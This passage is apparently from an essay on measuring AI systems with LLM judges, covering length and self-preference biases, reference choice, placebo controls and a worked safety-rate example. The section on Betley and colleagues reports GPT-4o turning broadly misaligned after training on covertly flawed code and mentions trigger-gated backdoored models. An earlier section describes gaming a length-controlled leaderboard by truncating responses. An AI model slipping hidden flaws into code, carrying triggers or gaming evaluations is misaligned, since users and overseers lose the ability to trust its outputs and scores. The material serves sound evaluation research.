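Here φ measures how strongly the judge responds to length, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The regression also flattens very large length gaps. After fitting it, they set the length gap to zero and recalculate the win rate. If response features are the counterpart of bonds, this balances one of them, length, by calculation, because the responses can't be made equally long after they are written.

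The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous responses, from 0.94 to 0.98, but the improvement just missed statistical significance. However, the correction created a new way to cheat. A developer could raise a system's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% by cutting most of its responses down to a few characters and leaving only the good ones whole, because the regression attributed the bad results to length. Limiting the size of φ reduced the inflated win rate to 12.2%.

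Length, like any feature an evaluator balances, can be part of quality. When it is, correcting for length removes credit the system earned. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the evaluator wants to compare the systems at equal length.

The number of words is a poor stand-in for the bias, because a correction based on it treats filler, impressive phrasing and useful detail alike. In Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight recent models ranked one another's answers to doctors' questions, and an answer twice as long ranked on average 1.31 places higher out of eight. Yet Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 judges marked down a good answer after someone had padded it. Xu and colleagues saw both reactions in one judge, GPT-4o mini. It marked down obvious filler but always chose the more elaborate of two equally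 accurate answers, even though the elaboration added only authoritative-sounding phrases.

### Why more comparisons do not separate quality from taste

Xu and colleagues prove that the problem goes deeper than the choice of a measure. In their model, the log-odds that the judge picks response a, shown first, over response b are:

θ<sub>a</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub> + c (x<sub>a</sub> − x<sub>b</sub>) + κ

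θ is the quality of a response, x is 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the judge's taste for elaboration, and κ is its slot preference. Now add any amount δ to the quality of every elaborate response and subtract δ from c. Every predicted verdict stays the same. If an elaborate answer beats a terse one 73% of the time, the two could be equally good with c at 1, or the elaborate one could be better by 1 with c at 0. Comparing them with other responses does not help, because the same trade-off runs through all of those comparisons too. Only κ is free of it, because the same pair can appear in both orders.

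More data doesn't help either. Xu and colleagues collected 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, the largest with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. In every set, they could change c, refit the qualities and match the verdicts exactly as well as before. Software that reports a value for c therefore relies on an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to the feature.

The proof does not apply to length-controlled AlpacaEval, which gives each system one overall quality instead of one for every response. Length then varies within a system while quality stays fixed, so the regression can estimate φ from that variation. But this works only if a system's longer responses are no better than its shorter ones after the regression adjusts for the instruction. That assumption is reasonable when the extra length is padding but doubtful when it adds detail.

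How much this matters depends on the task. LLMBar includes pairs of answers in which the worse one is superficially more attractive. On one subset of such pairs, correcting for length and format raised GPT-4o mini's agreement with the human verdicts from 58% to 86%, though Xu and colleagues used human labels to fit that correction. On SummEval, where people tend to prefer longer summaries, the method found 52% of the best summaries before correcting for length and 43% after a correction made without human labels. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and the feature being corrected for passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

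Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to test the correction against a few trusted labels and apply it only if the corrected ranking agrees with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more labels, the test never wrongly applied the correction in 6,000 trials, but those trials covered only 60 sets of responses, so the true failure rate for a set could still be as high as 6%. With 40 labels, the test applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where the correction would have helped.

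The other is to write the same content twice, once tersely and once with elaboration, and have the judge compare the two versions. Both have the same quality, so θ cancels and the log-odds are c + κ. Reversing the order then separates c from κ. This matched comparison measures the error instead of removing it, and it is the only approach in the paper that lets the comparisons themselves determine c. It requires a rewrite that leaves the quality unchanged, and it measures the judge's preference only for the kind of elaboration the evaluator added.

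To see which judges need correcting, Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers about the Moon. In each set, exactly five answers contained no false statements. They made some answers elaborate, whether or not they were accurate, and asked fifteen judges to compare the answers in pairs. The table shows, for six of the judges, the share of the five accurate answers that ranked in the top five.

| Judge | Sets of answers | Uncorrected (%) | Corrected for elaboration (%) |
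|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 50 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 64 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 56 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 93 | 87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Xu and colleagues found that the bias was strong in cheap judges, and they found none in frontier judges. The frontier result is weaker than it looks, partly because the samples are small. Spotting false statements about the Moon is also easy for a frontier model, so a mild preference for elaboration had little chance to change its top five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also found all five, despite an estimated preference for elaboration about a quarter as strong as Llama's. On harder questions, where the responses are closer in quality, the same preference could decide more verdicts.

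### The judge's own family

To find out whether a judge favours its own model family, an evaluator might compare the judge's support for that family with its support for the others. Awuni and colleagues show that this simple statistic mostly measures something else. They describe the support that judge j gives to candidate family c, meaning the family's average win rate under that judge, as:

P(j, c) = 50% + b<sub>c</sub> + γ<sub>jc</sub>

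b<sub>c</sub> is the strength of the candidate family according to all the judges, and γ<sub>jc</sub> is the extra support from this particular judge. Each of these terms averages zero across the four families. For a judge from family f, the simple statistic works out as 4/3 × (b<sub>f</sub> + γ<sub>ff</sub>), so a strong family makes its own judge look biased. In the data, the statistic had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the family.

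The solution is to keep the candidate fixed and change the judge. Awuni and colleagues take the support a family gets from its own judge and subtract the average support it gets from the other three. The difference, which they call the lift, is 4/3 × γ<sub>ff</sub>, because b<sub>f</sub> is in both numbers and cancels. The second column of the table follows from each judge's support averaging 50% over the four families.

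| Family | Support from its own judge (%) | That judge's support for other families (%) | Simple statistic (points) | Other judges' support for this family (%) | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 16.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 48.6 | 5.7 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 50.1 | −0.4 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

Qwen and Yi, as judges, both give their own family a lift of 7.6 points. The simple statistic shows Qwen as by far the most biased judge and Yi as not biased at all, because Qwen's responses were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest.

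This solution is also a matched comparison, but here the responses stay the same and the judges differ. The match is closer than when one judge compares two systems, because exactly the same texts appear on both sides and their quality must cancel. However, the comparison cannot detect a taste that the judges share, because that cancels too. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which corrects each judge towards the consensus of all the judges.

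Awuni and colleagues therefore took human verdicts into account on 248 comparisons with agreed human labels, but this did not reduce the judge's preference for its own family. Familiarity may explain part of the preference. On average, a judge gave each token of its own family's text about twice the probability it gave to other families' text, and allowing for this reduced the preference by 61%. This statistical association doesn't establish that familiarity causes the preference.

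The average lift of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring systems in one snapshot of AlpacaEval's top ten. It may also be an underestimate, because every pair whose verdict reversed when the answers were swapped counts as a tie and adds nothing to the lift. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 21.1 points, but those pairs are a selected group, and Qwen judged a larger share of them than of the full set.

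Ansari and colleagues used the same kind of match to study self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. For each of 620 medical questions, they subtracted the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the seven other judges gave that answer. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges were slightly more biased when the names of the models that wrote the answers were hidden than when they were shown.

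Win rates would have given a different picture here too. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also put Opus first overall, so its high win rate is not by itself evidence of extreme bias. Qwen3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the others, yet still placed them higher than the other judges did. The corrected measure has little room to register bias when the other judges already rank a model's answers near the top. They ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could not have moved them up by more than about one place. Its measured bias of 0.97 is close to that maximum, and is therefore a poor guide to how strong its preference would be among closer rivals.

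Not every study finds a preference of this kind. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the other judges did, while GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracts both the human scores and the average bias of judges from other families, and finds no family preference in any of the three families it tests. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a standard correction for family preference and have to measure it in the judges they use.

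In a safety evaluation, a judge that favors its own family makes related systems look safer than they are. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on risks to children, tested for this with 7,489 verdicts that marked single responses as acceptable or unacceptable. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each system's overall record, it found that judges were somewhat less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable. Correcting for this did not change the systems' ranking.

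## Choosing the reference and checking that errors cancel

A reference has to suit the question and match the system under study closely enough for the judge's errors to cancel. These aims can conflict. A company deciding whether to replace its chatbot with a rival's has to compare those two, even if they write so differently that the errors may not cancel. An evaluator with more freedom can choose an earlier version of the system, a rival, or a control built to differ in one respect.

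### Earlier versions and rivals

An earlier version usually shares its successor's model family and much of its style, so many of the judge's preferences affect both alike. It is also the obvious reference for deciding whether to release an update. But safety training often changes how a system refuses, and judges can react to that change. Li's software agents showed another mismatch, with judges wrongly accepting more failed patches from stronger agents than from weaker ones.

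Further training can also shift a model's behaviour whatever the training data contain. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends placebo controls to separate the effect of a particular change from this general drift. A placebo could be a copy of the old model trained for as long as the new one, but on unrelated, harmless text.

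Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a slow decline. If a developer accepts up to 1 percentage point more harmful responses with each update, the tenth update could be 10 points worse than the original even though every update passed its comparison. Keeping the original as a second reference would reveal the decline, though the original becomes a poorer match as the system changes.

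Rivals differ in more ways, and the choice of rival matters too. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, studied head-to-head benchmarks that compare every model with one fixed baseline. They used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on 750 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with one based on all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation with the all-pairs ranking was 0.96 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, but 0.82 when it was o3, the strongest model in the set.

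A very strong baseline wastes prompts. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts do little to distinguish the other models. On average, two models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts when compared against o3, but on 61% when compared against o3 Mini. To detect that one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ, an evaluator would need about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the baseline or 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark contains.

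Changing the baseline altered the correlation with human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Changing the judge altered it by 0.18 when the ranking used all pairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a middling baseline for ranking many models. When a study compares a new training method with an existing one, they recommend using the newly trained model as the baseline. A middling baseline makes the verdicts more informative, but it does not make the judge's errors equal.

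A judge that compares responses in pairs can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Calculated energies cannot be inconsistent in this way, because the energy change from A to B plus the change from B to C always equals the change from A to C, even if all three are wrong. The same is true of differences between scores given to single responses. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested four trios of models and found inconsistent preferences on 4% to 8% of instructions with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and on 21% to 23% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found no such loop in the average win rates of 20 models, but the ranking still depended on the baseline. Comparing all pairs of models raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964.

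### Controls that differ in one respect

A purpose-built control can show which part of a change caused an effect. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) used several such controls in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* to study a result they first reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. On selected questions unrelated to coding, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

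The original model shows that the training had an effect, but not which feature of the training was responsible. Three controls narrow this down:

| Control | What it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Very similar training on coding tasks | The code has no security flaws |
| Insecure code on request | The same insecure code | The user asks for it openly, for example for teaching |
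| Jailbreak training | Further training on undesirable answers | The model learns to comply with harmful requests |

None of these models became misaligned in a similar way. The second control is the closest match because its answers contain the same code as those in the original experiment, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intention. The assistant looks malicious when it inserts a flaw without telling the user, but helpful when the user has asked for one.

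That remains a hypothesis, partly because the control changes both the wording and the purpose of the requests. The model might have learned to misbehave only after a request for insecure code, and the test questions contained no such request. In a separate experiment, the researchers produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger.

The secure-code control also works as a placebo. In experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model's probabilities for misaligned answers changed rapidly early in training on both secure and insecure code, and the two models diverged only after about 40 training steps. Someone who compared the insecure-code model only with the untrained model could have attributed the early change to the insecure code.

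A control is useful only if it doesn't change the question being tested. In Crayton's study of invented facts, one comparison prompt allowed the model to answer as if the made-up film or city existed. This changed which answers followed the instructions, so the prompt would not have been a neutral reference even with a perfect scorer.

The natural reference for testing whether AI helps people with a dangerous task is a group of similar people without the AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups for an eight-week laboratory trial. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading language models with their safety filters off. Everyone received the same training in using language models before being assigned to a group, and the assessors did not know who was in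 which group.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

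Random assignment balances the groups on average, even in traits that nobody has thought to measure, whereas an evaluator comparing two finished chatbots can match them only on known features. The groups were also almost completely separate. Four people in the internet group reported occasional use of AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

A result can come from a study with a sound control group and still not apply to other tasks or models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group, but the problems were computer-based. The laboratory result is also specific to models from mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that those models frequently gave participants incorrect advice and that 2026 models did better, so the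 trial's small difference is a poor guide to how much current models could help.

### Safer than the reference, or safe

Two systems whose harm rates differ by 3 percentage points could have rates of 1% and 4%, or of 40% and 43%, and adding more systems of the same kind does not show which. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as substitutes for survey respondents, warns that a leaderboard of such models can hide the fact that all of them do worse than a simple statistical method. The paper recommends including simple baselines as a floor and the agreement between groups of real people as a ceiling.

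To get an absolute rate from a difference, the evaluator needs a reference whose true rate is known. In the notation of the score model, if the system-dependent errors cancel and the noise is small:

θ<sub>A</sub> = θ<sub>B</sub> + (S<sub>A</sub> − S<sub>B</sub>)

Hess's law turns a reaction energy into a heat of formation in the same way, and in both cases an error in the reference value carries over to the result. If θ<sub>B</sub> is 2 points too low, so is θ<sub>A</sub>. The error enters only once here, whereas the C<sub>60</sub> equation multiplied the error in corannulene's heat of formation by six. If the comparison gives a ratio instead of a difference, the error is multiplied by that ratio. For example, if a system gives 0.375 times as many violating responses as its reference, a reference rate of 4% puts the system's rate at 1.5%, but if the reference's true rate is 6%, the system's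 is 2.25%.

The known rate usually comes from human labels. If people read 500 of the reference's responses and find 25 harmful, the estimated rate is 5% with a standard error of about 1 point. That uncertainty carries over to the new system's estimated rate, and having the judge score another 100,000 responses does not reduce it. Any mistake the human raters share also carries over.

A few references have a known rate of harmful responses by design. A program that gives the same short refusal to every prompt never produces a harmful response, so everything the judge flags is a false alarm. Finding a faulty judge this way takes little effort. But a judge that never flags short refusals may still wrongly flag longer harmless answers, so the program is a poor match for a real chatbot.

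An evaluator can also test directly whether a system's failure rate is below a chosen threshold, without a second system, as *Noisy but Valid* does. The labels used to estimate the judge's error rates then connect the result to the true failure rate, a connection that a difference between two judged scores lacks.

### Comparisons that should find nothing

Before trusting a gap between two systems, an evaluator can test the procedure on a comparison where the gap should be zero. The simplest way is to compare two runs of the same system as if they came from different systems. A gap larger than chance would explain points to a fault in the procedure, such as different settings or a judge that changed between runs. In pairwise judging, the order of the answers can also create a gap unless the evaluator swaps them.

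This check cannot show whether the judge treats two different systems unequally. Both sets of answers come from the same system and share its usual length, tone and manner of refusal, so the judge's reactions to those features cancel. An effect can also pass the check easily, because almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's answers more than repeating the prompt does.

A harmless edit can serve as the reference for a meaningful one. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions, then swapped the patient's gender in each. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time after the swap and 14.1% of the time when the researchers paraphrased one sentence instead. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate by itself is not good evidence of gender bias.

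The harmless edit should be about as large as the edit of interest. On one question about patient care, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 6% of cases when paraphrasing altered 5% of the words and word pieces, and in 14% when it altered 60%. A small edit compared against a larger paraphrase could therefore look harmless when it was not.

Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study that found language models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Of 120 tests against matched paraphrases, only five were significant, all for exaggerated, expressive language on the smaller of two models. They also compared the effects of the edits with the models' random variation over ten answers per prompt. By that standard, 14 of 24 effects looked real, but 12 of the 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

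Finding no effect is informative only if the check can detect one, so the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more often than after a paraphrase.

An edit can have a systematic effect even if it changes about as many answers as a paraphrase does, because the count ignores direction. Suppose paraphrases change 7% of answers from yes to no and 7% from no to yes, while gender swaps change 12% one way and 3% the other. The totals are 14% and 15%, but only the gender swaps shift the overall rate of "yes" answers, by 9 points. Yang and colleagues found an effect of this kind in a test with short biographies. Changing a person's gender to female consistently made Qwen3-32B less inclined to answer "professor" rather than "nurse", yet gender swaps changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage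 points more often than paraphrases did.

The opposite mistake is to use a paraphrase that slightly changes the meaning, which inflates the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect.

### Feature tables and second opinions

To look for unequal judge errors, an evaluator can tabulate each system's average response length, refusal rate, share of refusals that include an explanation, and use of lists, citations and hedging. This takes little work because it needs no labels for harm. A large difference between the systems on one of these features means that the judge's errors may not cancel, but it doesn't prove this, because the feature may not affect the judge's verdicts.

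The table should include length even in a safety test. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that measured rates of harmful responses fall as the tested model produces more tokens, and suggest that the judge's errors may vary with length. The table should also list features of style separately rather than rely on a single overall measure. Awuni and colleagues included an overall measure in their study of family preference, and it did not predict the judges' verdicts, but it captured only broad similarity in meaning and style, not features such as lists or hedging. The table has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because balance on the features it lists does not show that other features are balanced.

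When the table shows an imbalance in a feature, the evaluator can edit only that feature in some responses and have the judge score them again. The change in score is an estimate of g<sub>f</sub>, the feature's effect on the judge. Multiplying this estimate by the difference in the feature between the two systems gives the size of the resulting error.

Labelling a sample from each system is more direct, but it takes many labels. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between false-alarm rates of about 20% and 30% takes 292 harmless responses from each system. Finding no significant difference in a smaller sample is weak evidence that the rates are equal.

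Additional judges can reveal errors that they do not share. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, relative to a panel with all four model families equally represented. Their panel agreed with the human consensus on only 57.1% of the comparisons, while always giving the most common answer would have achieved 42.1%. The spread between judges is therefore more useful than their average, though a narrow spread is reassuring only if the judges are unlikely to share a preference.

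Additional references are less useful than the chemistry suggests. If the judge scores responses one at a time, a third system C cannot test the measured gap between A and B, because subtracting the B-C gap from the A-C gap always gives the same number. Chemists learn something from a new reference because they also have an experimental value for it. Similarly, several AI references can check an absolute rate if their true rates are known, and disagreement between the results shows that a match is poor or a value is wrong. Researchers studying C<sub>60</sub> used their four reactions this way. In pairwise judging, a third system can also reveal circular preferences, but it cannot reveal that a judge always prefers the longer answer, because that preference is consistent.

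### The checks applied to one comparison

Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot to be safer and compares the new version with the old one on the same 2,000 prompts. The judge flags 179 of the old version's responses as harmful (8.95%) and 114 of the new version's (5.7%), so the new version's rate is 3.25 points lower. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

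The developer runs the old version a second time, and the judge flags 171 responses. The two runs differ by 0.4 points, which is within the range expected from chance. The developer then tests a placebo, a copy of the old version trained for just as long on unrelated, harmless conversations. The judge flags 187 of its responses, again a change of 0.4 points. Neither randomness nor further training in general seems to explain the new version's lead.

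The feature table shows that half of the old version's responses, but only a tenth of the new version's, are refusals that go on to explain why the request is dangerous or what the user could do instead. To test whether this matters, the developer deletes everything after the initial refusal in the old version's 1,000 such responses. People confirm that the deleted text was harmless. The judge flagged 80 of these responses before the deletion and 10 after, so the added text raises the chance of a flag by 7 percentage points. Such responses are 40 percentage points more common in the old version, so the added text accounts for 7% of 40, or 2.8 points, which is most of the measured lead.

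With the explanations removed from both versions, the new one leads by only 0.45 points, less than one standard error. The developer also has two other judges score the original responses:

| Measurement | Old version (%) | New version (%) | New version's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 8.95 | 5.70 | 3.25 |
| First judge, explanations removed | 5.45 | 5.00 | 0.45 |
| Second judge | 5.90 | 5.50 | 0.40 |
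| Third judge | 8.20 | 5.40 | 2.80 |
| True rate | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0.50 |

A majority vote would have given the wrong answer, because the explanations affect both the first and third judges. The average lead on the original responses is 2.15 points, more than four times the true lead. The wide range across judges, from 0.4 to 3.25 points, is a better sign that the errors don't cancel. The developer can report that the new version is probably not much worse than the old one, but would need nearly 10,000 prompts for a measured lead of 0.45 points to be statistically significant.

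To estimate the new version's absolute rate, the developer then has people read all 2,000 responses from the old version and from a rival chatbot. They find true rates of 5% and 2%. The first judge had flagged 3.5% of the rival's responses, so the two references give different answers for the new version:

From the old version: 5.0 + 5.7 − 8.95 = 1.75%

From the rival: 2.0 + 5.7 − 3.5 = 4.2%

The rival comes from a different developer but explains its refusals as rarely as the new version does, so it is the better match. Without the explanations, the judge flags 2.8% of the rival's responses, and the two estimates become 4.55% and 4.2%. The estimates still differ mainly because the judge misses a tenth of harmful responses, so it slightly understates the difference between the rival and the new version.
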